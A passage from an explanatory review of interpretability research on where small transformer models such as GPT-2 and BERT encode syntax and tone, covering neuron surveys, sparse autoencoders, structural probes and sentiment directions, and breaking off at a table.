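M₁ and M₂ are the averages of two equal-sized groups, and s₁ and s₂ are their standard deviations. Suppose a neuron averages 1.2 on formal sentences and 0.4 on informal ones, with a standard deviation of 0.4 in both groups. Then d = 0.8 / 0.4 = 2. If the activations follow a bell curve in each group, a cut-off halfway between the averages would sort 84% of sentences correctly.

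Many neurons are silent most of the time, and d can understate how informative they are. For example, a neuron might reach 5.0 on 2% of formal sentences and stay at zero on everything else. Its mean activation would be 0.1 on formal sentences and 0 on the rest, with standard deviations of 0.7 and 0, so d would be only about 0.2. But every sentence that activates it would be formal, giving it 100% precision and 2% recall. It therefore helps to report precision and recall next to d.

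Searching a whole model also inflates the best score. With 100 sentences in each group, a neuron unrelated to formality will usually have a d within about 0.14 of zero, but the highest of 36,864 such neurons would reach about 0.6 by chance. A researcher who picks the top neuron therefore has to measure its d again on new sentences.

### Words and themes in a 16-layer model

In an early study of neurons by depth, Geva and colleagues examined a 16-layer model with 247 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia. They picked ten neurons at random from each layer, and graduate students in language processing read the 25 texts that activated each neuron most strongly. The students counted a pattern if it appeared in at least three of those texts. They labeled it "shallow" if the same words recurred and "semantic" if the same topic did.

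Every neuron examined responded to at least one identifiable pattern, and to 3.6 on average. Shallow patterns dominated layers 1 to 9, and semantic patterns became more common in layers 10 to 16, starting at a relative depth of about 0.6. For example, a neuron in layer 1 responded to texts ending in "substitutes", and one in layer 16 responded to texts about television shows. Some neurons combined both kinds of pattern, such as one in layer 6 that responded to military texts ending in "base" or "bases".

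These labels depend on the judgement of one student per neuron, but a second experiment with no human labelling supports them. Geva and colleagues took 100 neurons from each layer, deleted one word from each of the 50 texts that activated each neuron most, and measured how far the activation changed. Deleting the last word changed the activation less in the upper layers than in the lower ones, which is consistent with upper neurons depending on more than the latest word.

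For each neuron, the researchers also compared the word it promoted most with the word that actually came next in the text that activated it most strongly. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. The match rate began rising at layer 11 and reached 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% for a random guess. Late neurons thus both recognise a theme and predict the next word, so a layer that looks "semantic" may partly be preparing output.

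The students in this survey had no category for grammar or tone, and a pattern such as "ends with 'substitutes'" describes vocabulary. The survey therefore doesn't show that syntax comes first, although readers sometimes take it as evidence for that. Its evidence about topic is more direct, but it concerns the neurons that respond to a theme. Attention can put information about the theme into the residual stream several layers before those neurons.

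### Silent neurons, word detectors and position

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, studied OPT models ranging from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. The activation function in these models sets negative values to zero, so the researchers only had to record whether each neuron was on or off. Many neurons in the first half of the network never came on over more than 20 million tokens. These "dead" neurons made up over 70% of some layers in the largest model, but the second half of the network had hardly any.

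Among neurons in the first half of the layers that activated at all, many responded to particular words. Voita and colleagues counted a neuron as a token detector if one to five tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activations and it activated at least 95% of the time when one of them appeared. Most detectors covered variants of one word, such as "school", "School" and "schools". The 66-billion-parameter model had 5,351 token detectors. Smaller models had fewer, so the tendency is weaker in a model like OPT-125M than that count suggests.

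Over 80% of the detectors had output weights pointing away from the tokens that activated them. A "weather" neuron, for instance, promoted "patterns" and "conditions" and suppressed "weather". When word identity is harder to read with a probe in later layers, these neurons may have deleted some of that information rather than just made it harder to read.

A third group of neurons responded to a token's position in the text, regardless of the text's topic. OPT-125M has ten such neurons in its second layer. Each is active over certain ranges of positions, and together they cover all 2,048 positions without redundancy. Across the models, positional neurons were common in roughly the first third of the layers and appeared again later with weaker patterns. Position correlates with both syntax and topic, because grammatical subjects tend to come early in a sentence and articles tend to name their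 topic at the start.

Voita and colleagues suggest that the halves differ because early layers handle a limited set of words and phrases, which can each have their own neuron, while later layers handle too many meanings for that. They cite earlier research for the claim about later layers but do not test it. The 350-million-parameter OPT model is an exception, with no dead neurons and no comparable concentration on particular words. Unlike the other OPT models, it applies normalisation after each attention step and MLP. BERT does too, so results from the other OPT models are a poor guide to BERT.

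### Phrases and kinds of document in Pythia

Gurnee and colleagues used a more targeted method called sparse probing, which limits a linear probe to k neurons. Setting k = 1 identifies the single neuron that best separates texts with a property from texts without it. They tested over 100 properties in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

"Finding Neurons in a Haystack" searched the early layers for neurons that recognise 21 compound terms, such as "social security", whose parts mean something else when they stand alone. Many neurons separated a term from its parts almost perfectly but also responded to many unrelated phrases. Adding the activations of three such neurons from one layer of Pythia-1B isolated "social security" nearly perfectly. The evidence comes from the second to fourth layers, because the first MLP in a Pythia model has access only to the current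 token.

The middle layers contained neurons that responded to the kind of text as a whole, such as French, US patent documents or code in the programming language Go. One neuron in the seventh of Pythia-1B's 16 layers (relative depth 0.44) activated on the word "return" only when the surrounding code was in Go. To test whether the models use these neurons, the researchers set individual neurons to zero. In Pythia-70M, removing the French neuron raised the prediction error on French text by 8% and left other text nearly unaffected. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, removing a French neuron raised the error on French text by 0.2%. A single neuron can therefore matter much more in a very small model, although these figures come from one neuron in each.

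The survey finds neurons for short phrases in earlier layers than neurons for document-level context, which agrees with Geva and colleagues, but its context neurons sit nearer the middle of the model than the top. The two surveys define their categories differently. A patent differs from a news story in subject, grammar and style, so a neuron that responds to patents could belong under any of the three. For parts of speech, Gurnee and colleagues compare models of different sizes by the score of each model's best layer, which does not show where in the stack those neurons are.

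### Why one neuron responds to unrelated things

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more properties than it has neurons by using a combination of neurons for each property.

If each phrase activates exactly two of four neurons, A to D, the six possible pairs can distinguish six phrases. Neuron A responds to three of the phrases, so it looks polysemantic, but the active pair identifies the phrase. With 3,072 neurons, there are about 4.7 million pairs. The scheme fails when two phrases are present at once, since all four neurons being active could mean AB and CD, or AC and BD. Gurnee and colleagues point out that phrases of a given length avoid this problem, because only one of them can end at any given token. A text can be both French and legal, so mixing properties like these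 is more likely to cause ambiguity. That would explain why the mixed neurons were in early layers and the less mixed ones in middle layers.

Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to recover the separate properties from the mixture. The method starts from an internal vector x, and an encoder computes a long list of feature activations:

f = ReLU(W_enc (x − b_pre) + b_enc)

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. A decoder then tries to rebuild x from the list:

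x̂ = W_dec f + b_pre

Training adjusts the weights W and the constants b to minimise ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fⱼ. The first term penalises errors in the copy, and the second penalises every active feature, so the autoencoder learns to describe each vector with a few of its many features. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction. In the example above, the combination A and B could become one feature and C and D another. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) applied this method to a small language model in which one neuron was active in many unrelated contexts, including academic citations.

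The copy is never exact, and whatever the features miss stays unexplained. The researcher also chooses the number of features, and increasing it may split a single feature into several narrower ones.

### A feature for "tone" in GPT-2 small

Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, includes one that seems relevant to where tone is encoded. It belongs to an autoencoder that Joseph Bloom trained on GPT-2 small's residual stream between the sixth and seventh layers, at a relative depth of 0.5. The autoencoder has 24,576 features, 32 for every coordinate of the stream. GPT-3.5 Turbo labelled the feature "adjectives related to the style or attitude of writing or speaking", and GPT-4o mini labelled it "references to a particular tone or mood".

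These are different claims, since "bitter" describes an attitude and "the mood in the room" refers to mood. The output words suggest something narrower than either. The feature most strongly promotes "deaf", with a score of 1.25, ahead of "tone" at 0.99. "Deaf" naturally follows "tone", so at least part of the feature's activity probably relates to the word "tone" and its set phrases.

Both labels describe text that mentions tone, such as "His tone was bitter", rather than text that is bitter without saying so, such as "Thanks a lot, you've ruined everything". Neuronpedia gives the feature's density as 0.027%, meaning it activates on about 850 of the 3.1 million tokens in its sample. Every passage has some tone, so a feature this rare can't be tracking tone in general. To find out whether it tracks one particular tone, a researcher would have to run it on bitter and friendly passages that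 never use words like "tone" or "mood".

Bloom trained autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer of GPT-2 small, so finding this feature in a middle layer is no evidence that the model encodes tone mainly there.

### The dispute of 2026 over neurons

Sparse autoencoders became popular because neurons seemed unreadable, but several groups of researchers disputed that in 2025 and 2026, for example in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked how few units are needed to reproduce a model's behaviour when all the others are held at their average activation. Earlier comparisons had used the coordinates of the MLP's output instead of its hidden neurons. In Llama 3.1 8B, switching to the hidden neurons reduced the number of units needed by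 a factor of about 100, and a better way of ranking the neurons closed the remaining gap to autoencoder features. About 200 neurons were enough for subject-verb agreement. Each neuron may still have more than one meaning, since these results show only that few neurons matter for a given task.

Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire went further in October 2026, estimating in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that about 90% of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activations. In 2023, the median neuron in *Towards Monosemanticity* had scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and only about 1.7% of neurons in an OpenAI project had counted as interpretable.

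Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixture to neurons that start with one meaning and extend to related ones during training. One example first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". These responses look unrelated only to someone who doesn't know the steps between them. The number of neurons with "one job" depends on how far down the list of activations one reads and how broadly one defines a job, and Cammarata offers the 90% figure as a rough guide.

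Counting poles also makes comparison with GPT-2 less direct. In Qwen models, a neuron's activation can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive, so one neuron could respond to two unrelated things and still count as two clean poles. GPT-2's activation function never goes below about −0.17, so its neurons have practically one pole each.

A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested the idea on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many MLPs. Setting the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations to zero for each token raised the prediction error by only 2.9%. Given a written description of a neuron, a judge model could tell passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy contrast, however, because a description like "legal language" would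 pass even if the neuron responded only to contracts. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines what a neuron adds rather than what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates on a text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on another about who wrote the fourth Gospel. It adds "John" in both cases, although its inputs make it look polysemantic. An automatic description of those inputs didn't mention the name. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

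This answers only half of the objection if we want to know what a layer encodes. The "John" neuron has a clear effect, but its activation alone isn't enough to tell whether the text is about software or scripture. In the companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) similarly found that single neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

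Two replies to Goodfire raised the question of how far its results extend. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) notes that one purpose of this research is to predict how models behave on unfamiliar inputs. The choice of test texts is therefore important, as the "Schönhe" neuron shows.

The other reply is more relevant to small models. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 models must keep for each token to limit the rise in prediction error to 2.9%. The largest Gemma 3 model, with 27 billion parameters, needed 21.5% of its neurons. The smallest, with 270 million, needed 37.9%, or about 14,000 of its roughly 37,000 neurons. GPT-2 small has about the same total number of neurons, but no comparable measurement exists for it. If it resembles the small Gemma model, descriptions based only on a neuron's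 strongest activations would miss more of what the model uses than they do in the large models on which Cammarata and Tigges and colleagues base their case.

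## Where syntax is found

In GPT-2 small, linear probes predict a word's part of speech best after layer 3 and its grammatical role best after layer 5. In BERT-base, probes reconstruct a sentence's whole grammatical tree best from layers 6 to 9. Both models have twelve layers, so there are sound results for placing syntax either early or in the middle. Researchers who disagree are often examining different parts of syntax, or measuring the same part differently.

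### The order of tasks in BERT

Tenney and colleagues tested BERT in 2019 on eight labelling tasks. For each task, the probe received only the vectors for one or two stretches of a sentence. To label the link between "surgeon" and "closed" in "The surgeon closed the wound", for example, it received the vectors for those two words, so any information it used about the rest of the sentence had to be in them already.

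The tasks included parts of speech, constituents (phrases such as "the wound"), dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). Each task's expected layer is the average layer, weighted by how much each layer improved the score. The expected layers rose in the order listed, and the ranking was much the same in BERT-base and BERT-large. Older language software tagged the words, then parsed the sentence, then worked out the meaning, and Tenney and colleagues concluded that BERT had learned a similar sequence.

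The ranking describes averages, and individual sentences can depart from it. In BERT-base, probes on "he smoked toronto in the playoffs" first labelled "toronto" as a place. After they had labelled it as the thing being smoked, the label changed to an organisation, the sports team. In another sentence, "china today" was the name of a television network. The probes first labelled "today" as a common noun and a date, and only in later layers as part of a proper noun. So even a word's part of speech can be resolved only in later layers when the word is ambiguous.

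Syntax was also easier to locate than meaning. A probe with access to all the layers put most of its weight on a few of them for the syntactic tasks, but spread its weight almost evenly for semantic relations.

### Trees as distances

Also in 2019, John Hewitt and Christopher Manning looked for the grammatical tree of a sentence in the geometry of BERT's vectors. A dependency tree links each word to the word it depends on. In "The surgeon closed the wound quickly", "surgeon", "wound" and "quickly" depend on "closed", and each "the" depends on its noun. The tree distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them, which is 1 for "surgeon" and "closed", 2 for "surgeon" and "wound", and 3 for "wound" and the first "the".

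Hewitt and Manning's structural probe is a matrix B that maps the model's vectors into a smaller space, usually of 64 dimensions. For words i and j with vectors hᵢ and hⱼ, the squared distance in that space is

d(i, j)² = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

Training adjusts B to minimize the average difference between the squared distances and the tree distances over all pairs of words in the training sentences. To get a tree for a new sentence, the researcher connects its words using the set of links with the smallest total distance (a minimum spanning tree). The attachment score is the share of links in the correct tree that this procedure recovers, ignoring their direction and type.

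The distances are squared because ordinary distances can't always match the number of links between words. "Surgeon", "wound" and "quickly" are each one link from "closed" and two links from one another. With ordinary distances, two points that are both 1 away from a centre can be 2 apart only if they lie on opposite sides of it, and three points can't all be opposite one another. Squared distances can match the link counts if every link has length 1 and is at right angles to all the others, because a path of n links then ends √n from its start, and the square of that is n. Sixty-four dimensions are enough to do this for a sentence of up to 65 words.

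Hewitt and Manning recovered syntax trees best from layers 6 to 9 of BERT-base. Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, measured more finely, reading the residual stream after each attention step and each MLP. The best of the 26 reading points, numbered from 0, was number 16 in both BERT-base and GPT-2 small. In BERT-base, this point lies between the attention step and the MLP of layer 8. Whole trees are thus easiest to recover about two thirds of the way up both models.

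### Why some say "early" and others "middle"

The expected layer shows where a score rises, while a comparison of single layers shows where it peaks. If a score rises steeply in the lowest layers and then slowly after that, the expected layer will be early and the peak later. Tenney and colleagues' results for BERT-large show a similar split between early gains and a reliance on later layers, so the paper could be cited for either view. Its claim about order is also relative, since syntax can come earlier than meaning without being near the bottom of the model.

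Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, questioned whether BERT's layers follow the order of the traditional pipeline. Across the eight tasks, a task's place in that pipeline correlated strongly with its expected layer (0.93) but only weakly with the centre of gravity of the probe's weights (0.32, which with eight tasks could easily be chance). For six of the eight tasks, the largest single gain came in the first layer.

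Niu and colleagues' main objection concerns the semantic tasks, whose gains are spread over nearly the whole model. A task with perfectly even gains over 24 layers has an expected layer of 12.5, the average of the numbers 1 to 24. A task with most of its gains in the early layers has a lower expected layer. Semantic tasks can therefore rank as "later" even if meaning doesn't appear at any particular layer. Niu and colleagues think the data fit equally well with surface, syntactic and semantic information running in parallel through all the layers, with the semantic information spread more evenly.

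They also re-examined a third well-known result from 2019. Ganesh Jawahar and colleagues had probed BERT-base on ten tasks, one layer at a time, and concluded that surface information is at the bottom, syntax in the middle and meaning at the top. These were the best layers:

| Original group | What the probe had to predict | Best layer of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Surface | Length of the sentence | 3 |
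| Surface | Which word it contains | 4 |
| Syntactic | Depth of the tree | 6 |
| Syntactic | Sequence of main phrases | 7 |
| Syntactic | Whether two neighbouring words have changed places | 9 |
| Semantic | Number of the subject | 6 |
| Semantic | Number of the object | 7 |
| Semantic | Tense | 9 |
| Semantic | Whether two joined clauses have changed places | 9 |
| Semantic | Whether an odd noun or verb has replaced the original | 12 |

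The surface tasks peak at lower layers than the rest. But across the 15 possible pairs of a syntactic and a semantic task, the semantic task peaks later in eight, earlier in three and at the same layer in four. This is a rank correlation of 0.27 (Kendall's τ, which is 1 for a perfect order and 0 for none).

Niu and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in this objection in a footnote. Subject number, object number and tense are arguably grammar, though Jawahar and colleagues classed them as semantic. If we move these tasks to the syntactic group, all six syntactic tasks peak at layers 6 to 9, the same range that Hewitt and Manning found for trees. The two remaining semantic tasks peak at layers 9 and 12, so the regrouped table fits the pipeline better than the original, but two tasks are far too few to show where BERT encodes meaning.

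The peaks are also shallow. For tense, the largest difference between layers 6 and 11 was 0.3 percentage points. To test how stable such results are, Niu and colleagues built a probe called GridLoc that learns, for each sentence, how much weight to give each layer and each word. They trained it with 20 random seeds, recording it over 30 rounds. The layer with the most weight varied from sentence to sentence, with a standard deviation of 0.6 to 2.4 layers depending on the task, and also changed with the seed. The choice of word was steadier. For subject number, the probe nearly always put its weight on the subject noun or its ending, regardless of the layer.

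Tree depth was the exception, because the probe used different words at different layers. Prepositions got the most weight at layer 3.2 on average, and nouns at layer 7.3. A statement such as "tree depth is at layer 6" can therefore average over several kinds of evidence from very different layers.

### What 337 articles report

*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 articles on syntax in transformer language models, collected up to July 2025. Fifty-six of the probing studies reported where in the model syntax was easiest to detect, most often the middle layers. These studies typically described the encoding there as stronger than elsewhere, without claiming that other layers lack it. They also drew the border between "middle" and "upper" layers differently, so the count can't distinguish between locations a layer or two apart.

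Of 147 probing studies, 85% reported recovering syntactic information. Graichen and colleagues warn that successes are more likely to be published. A high success rate may also be weak evidence of how well a model handles grammar. In behavioural tests, models did better on parts of speech and agreement than on hierarchical structure or negation, but the probing studies succeeded at about the same rate for all four.

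The evidence in the review is narrow. BERT accounts for 30% of the results, and BERT and its variants for 58%. English is the only language in 69% of the articles. Only 13% of the studies compare models that read in both directions with models that read from left to right. The finding that syntax is in the middle layers is therefore mostly about English in BERT and its variants.

Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, trained probes to tell normal sentences from ones damaged by randomly inserting, deleting or shuffling words. In six left-to-right models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, the probes generally did best on the middle layers, though the signal was spread across most layers. They also worked on test sentences written by linguists. The probes were worse than the models' own sentence probabilities at telling plausible sentences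 from implausible ones, so they were probably not just detecting odd meanings.

### Parts of speech

Identifying a word's part of speech takes little context, so this information is hard to tie to a particular layer. A probe can already identify most parts of speech from BERT's embeddings, so the layers above can only help with ambiguous words.

*Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) looked for parts of speech in the features of sparse autoencoders at three depths of a larger model, from layer 2 to layer 30. Accuracy was 87%, 88% and 87%. Macro F1, which gives rare and common categories equal weight, rose only from 0.77 to 0.79 and 0.81. Because the scores change so little, it makes more sense to say that parts of speech are available from almost the start onward than to name a best layer.

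The most detailed results by layer for GPT-2 small come from *Looking for Grammar in all the Right Places*, a blog post written after a stay in OpenAI's Scholars Program. The post describes linear probes trained on the embeddings and on each of the twelve layers. The probe's loss, a measure of its errors, was lowest at layer 3 for both coarse and fine part-of-speech labels. For dependency labels such as "subject" or "object", the loss fell steadily up to layer 5 and then rose.

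The author then moved the labels by one position, so that the probe had to predict the grammatical role of the next word instead of the current one. The loss was now high in the first half of the model and lowest at layer 8. In "The surgeon closed the wound", for instance, a probe at layer 5 would best identify "surgeon" as the subject, and a probe at layer 8, reading the same word, would best predict that a verb comes next. In a left-to-right model, then, the upper layers still encode syntax after probe accuracy on the current word drops, but they hold more about the grammar of the next word.

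These numbers are uncertain. The author kept only sentences whose label sequence matched one from an existing set of grammatical sentences. That makes a word's role easier to guess from its position, which GPT-2 receives with the embeddings. The author did not run a control task, and judged layers partly by how quickly the probes trained, which can depend on the size of the vectors, and that size differs between layers. The order of the three peaks (3, 5 and 8) is plausible, but the exact layers could change with a different set of sentences.

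### Trees in a model that reads from left to right

Whole syntax trees are harder to recover from GPT-2 than from BERT, because GPT-2 can't update its vector for an early word when a later word makes the structure clear. Eisape, Gangireddy and colleagues still recovered trees from GPT-2 almost as well as from bidirectional models of similar size in *Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models* (2022). The correlation between predicted and true tree distances was 0.85 for GPT-2 XL (1.6 billion parameters), the same as for BERT-base.

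An ambiguous sentence shows how this is possible. In "Even though the band left the party", "the party" seems to be the object of "left". If the sentence continues with "went on", "party" is the subject of a new clause and "left" has no object. Before "went" was added, the structural probe on GPT-2 small linked "party" to "left". The vector for "went" was closer to "party" than the vector for "left" was, so the shortest set of links now joined "party" to "went" instead of "left". The new vector alone altered the tree, since the earlier vectors had not changed.

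Eisape and colleagues also built probes that imitate a parser, reading one word at a time and deciding whether to join the latest pieces of the tree or read the next word. A probe that made these decisions with a small neural network parsed better than one restricted to distances. So the distances capture only part of the syntactic information in GPT-2's vectors, although a non-linear probe is also more able to learn the task on its own.

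The choice of measure affects where syntax trees appear to be. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) trained structural probes on 32 models, from 14 million to 8 billion parameters, and found the best layer in the first half of most of them. They first subtracted each word's embedding from its vector at every layer to reduce the influence of the word's own meaning. Vigneaux and colleagues found the best point in GPT-2 small in the second half of the model. When layers near the peak score about equally well, a change of procedure could easily produce this difference.

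### Small phrases first, or everything at once

The parts of a syntax tree may become readable at different layers, which a peak for the whole tree doesn't show. *Derivational Probing* separated a sentence's frame, which is the main verb and the words that depend directly on it, from the phrases inside the sentence. In "The concert caused a major stir", the frame links "caused" to "concert" and "stir", and the phrases are "the concert" and "a major stir". The researchers trained structural probes on 40,000 single-clause sentences from Wikipedia and calculated the expected layer for links in the frame and for links within the phrases.

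In BERT-base and BERT-large, the links inside phrases had lower expected layers than the main frame of the sentence in all four sentence types tested. BERT's trees thus seem to form from the bottom up, starting with small phrases. In GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, the expected layers of phrases and frame were close together. The two families differ in both training objective and reading direction, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

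The distance between words could also explain the bottom-up result. The words in a phrase such as "a major stir" are neighbours, while a main verb can be several words from its subject. If links between neighbours are easier to read at every layer, phrases will look complete at earlier layers, however the model handles grammar. Other work on structural probes gives some reason to suspect this.

### Links that the probes miss

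*Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) tested which syntactic links structural probes get wrong. It used layer 16 of BERT-large (340 million parameters, 24 layers) and of two models with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. Because it tested only one layer per model, its results don't show which layers encode syntax.

The distance between words affected the probe's accuracy most. In simple sentences such as "The mouse quickly and silently moves", the adverbs separate the subject from its verb without adding another noun. A distance of three words lowered accuracy on the subject-verb link by about 40 percentage points. Links deep inside a tree were also harder to recover. At a depth of ten links, the probe did no better than the raw distances between the model's vectors. The predictability of the words made little difference.

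A second noun next to the verb caused errors even in short sentences. In "The keys to the cabinet are big", the probe tended to attach "are" to "cabinet" as well as to "keys". It made more mistakes when both nouns had the same number, as in "the keys to the cabinets are", than when only the true subject agreed with the verb. The problem was milder in BERT-large, which attends in both directions. Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest that the errors may arise because the training sentences contain mostly links between neighbours, because the model stores syntax in a form that a linear probe distorts, or because the model itself does not represent these structures correctly.

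Vigneaux and colleagues broke down the attachment score by type of link in BERT-base, GPT-2 small and three other models. Fixed expressions and the auxiliary verbs of passives were among the easiest. The hardest were links between clauses, as between "left" and "rained" in "She left because it rained". Clause links of that kind are about as common in the test corpus as passive auxiliaries, so rarity didn't explain the difference. Most of the variation followed from how far apart the linked words usually are and how varied the words they attach to are. A determiner nearly always attaches to a nearby noun, while a "because" clause can attach to almost any verb.

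The researchers also repeated the analysis on a version of RoBERTa, a model closely related to BERT, that had been trained on sentences with their words in random order. None of the results held for this version. The patterns therefore depend on word order in the training text, not just on which words tend to occur together.

A single attachment score mostly reflects short, common links, such as those between the words in "the wound" and "surgeon closed". The finding that trees are most readable at layers 6 to 9 of BERT-base is therefore mainly evidence about these links, and much less about how BERT connects a verb to a distant subject in a long sentence.

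### Agreement

For subject-verb agreement, a model has to choose between "avoid" and "avoids" according to a subject that may be several words back. The subject's number, which a probe on BERT-base detects best at layer 6, is easy to confuse with the connection between the subject and its verb. A model could represent "senators" as plural at every layer and still choose "avoids" to agree with a nearer singular noun.

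*Derivational Probing* tested BERT on sentences such as "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes". BERT-base gave the correct version a higher probability in 984 of 1,000 cases, and BERT-large in 983. In one sentence that BERT-base got right, the probe joined the subject and verb at around layer 5, after the words of the subject phrase were in place. In the failures, the sentence's main frame tended to form earlier than usual in BERT-base and later than usual in BERT-large. The paper takes this as evidence that there is a best time to form the frame, neither too early nor too late.

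The evidence for such a best time is thin. It rests on 16 failures in one model and 17 in the other, and the error bars show variation between training runs of the probe, not between sentences. The failures illustrated in the paper are also odd examples. In "The consultants behind the architects avoid spicy dishes", both nouns are plural, so confusion about which one was the subject can't explain why BERT-base preferred "avoids".

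### From readable trees to correct grammar

If models rely on the trees that probes recover, models with more readable trees might make fewer grammatical mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues tested this across their 32 models, which include GPT-2 small and Pythia-410M but not BERT. They measured grammar with BLiMP, a set of 67,000 sentence pairs in which one sentence is acceptable and the other contains an error, such as "Many girls insulted themselves" and "Many girls insulted herself". A model passes a pair if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability.

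Attachment scores from the structural probe explained about 5% of the differences in BLiMP accuracy between models. On average, one extra point of attachment score went with 0.13 extra points on BLiMP, but this relationship was not statistically significant. A different probe, which predicts the word that each word depends on, showed no relationship with BLiMP accuracy. Accuracy correlated significantly with the structural probe's scores in only one of 13 areas of grammar, agreement between pronouns and their antecedents, as in the example with "themselves".

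The researchers doubt even that result, because a control probe that should have had nothing to do with grammar predicted how well models handle irregular word forms. The probe predicts the similarity in meaning between two words with the same part of speech. With many comparisons across only 32 models, an occasional strong correlation is to be expected.

Agarwal and colleagues also examined individual models on some of the hardest tests of agreement and questions. They checked whether the probe recovered the one link that decides the answer, such as the link between subject and verb. In three of four tests, the probe and the model were both right or both wrong in only 40 to 60% of cases for most models. If each were right half the time for unrelated reasons, they would match about 50% of the time.

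This is good evidence against using a probe's score to judge how well a model handles grammar, but weaker evidence about whether models use syntax internally. A sample of 32 models could miss a modest relationship, and the researchers didn't alter any vectors to see the effect. The probe may also cause some of the mismatches. If it attaches verbs to the nearest noun, as Diego-Simón and colleagues found, it will fail on sentences that the model handles correctly.

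Interventions directly test whether a model uses the syntactic information it encodes. Arora and colleagues looked for the MLP neurons responsible for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. For example, after "The secretaries near the cars", the model should prefer "have" to "has". The researchers ranked neurons by their estimated effect on this preference, using 300 pairs of sentences that differ in whether the subject is singular or plural. They then kept the top neurons active, fixed all the others at their average activation, and tested the model on 40 new pairs.

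The researchers scored a set of neurons in two ways. Faithfulness is 1 if the selected neurons alone preserve the model's normal preference for the right verb. Completeness is 0 if switching off just those neurons removes the preference as thoroughly as switching off all the MLP neurons. A set that passes both tests is enough to produce the behaviour, and the model has no adequate substitute for it elsewhere in its MLPs. About 100 of the model's 458,752 MLP neurons were enough to control agreement, and about 200 brought both scores close to ideal. The number of distinct neurons may be smaller, because the researchers counted a neuron once for each word position at which it mattered.

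Llama's agreement thus depends on a small, identifiable set of neurons in its MLPs, while Agarwal and colleagues found almost no link between readable trees and correct grammar. These results are compatible because, to choose "have", a model only needs information at the right position about whether one noun is singular or plural. It doesn't need a full tree that a linear probe can read. The neurons are only one part of the mechanism, since attention heads continued to work normally in Arora and colleagues' experiment and are the only parts of the model that can carry the information that "secretaries" is plural past "cars". Counting the neurons across the whole model also doesn't show at which depth agreement happens.

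The closest counterpart for small models is the work of Eisape and colleagues, who used their parsing probes to change GPT-2's vectors. When they pushed the vectors towards one reading of an ambiguous opening, such as "Even though the band left the party", the model became more likely to predict continuations that fit that reading. At least in sentences like this, the syntax that a probe can read from GPT-2 also affects which words the model predicts.

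## Where tone is found

In GPT-2 small, the embeddings alone separate "wonderful" from "dreadful", but the vector for "doubt" in "Don't doubt it" looks positive only after several layers. Researchers have traced sentiment more closely than any other part of tone in small models. They disagree about how deep in the model emotion is encoded. Most of the evidence on formality and personal style comes from models with 7 or 9 billion parameters, and the main study of literary style in a GPT-2 model examined only the top third of its layers.

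### A single direction for sentiment

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, asked whether one direction in the residual stream could represent sentiment. They filled a template with different words to get sentences such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it. Conclusion: This movie is", using 55 adjectives to find the direction and keeping 30 for testing. At each layer, they collected the vectors at the adjective. The simplest way to get a direction from these vectors is to subtract one average from another:

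d = (average over positive adjectives) − (average over negative adjectives)

Another method, 2-means clustering, splits the vectors into two groups without using labels and takes the line between the groups' centres. The researchers also tried a logistic probe, the direction of greatest variation among the vectors, and distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction for its effect on the model's predictions. All five methods found roughly the same direction in the first layer of GPT-2 small, where the cosine similarity between any two of the directions was between 0.73 and 0.99 (1 means identical and 0 means unrelated).

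The dot product of d with any token's vector gives that token a sentiment score. Tigges and colleagues scored tokens from ordinary web text, took the top and bottom 0.1%, and had GPT-4 judge their sentiment in context. GPT-4 agreed with the score for 78% of the tokens when the direction came from 2-means and 89% when it came from the logistic probe. So a direction found from a few dozen adjectives in one film-review template also works on other text.

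The next table shows how well 2-means, fitted to the adjectives, sorted new words in GPT-2 small at selected layers. The verbs come from the same template as the adjectives, and the adverbs come from a different one, in which a traveller walks somewhere in a cheerful or gloomy way. Layer 0 is the embeddings, and layer 12 is the output of the last layer.

| Layer | New adjectives (%) | Verbs (%) | Adverbs (%) |
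|---|---|---|---|
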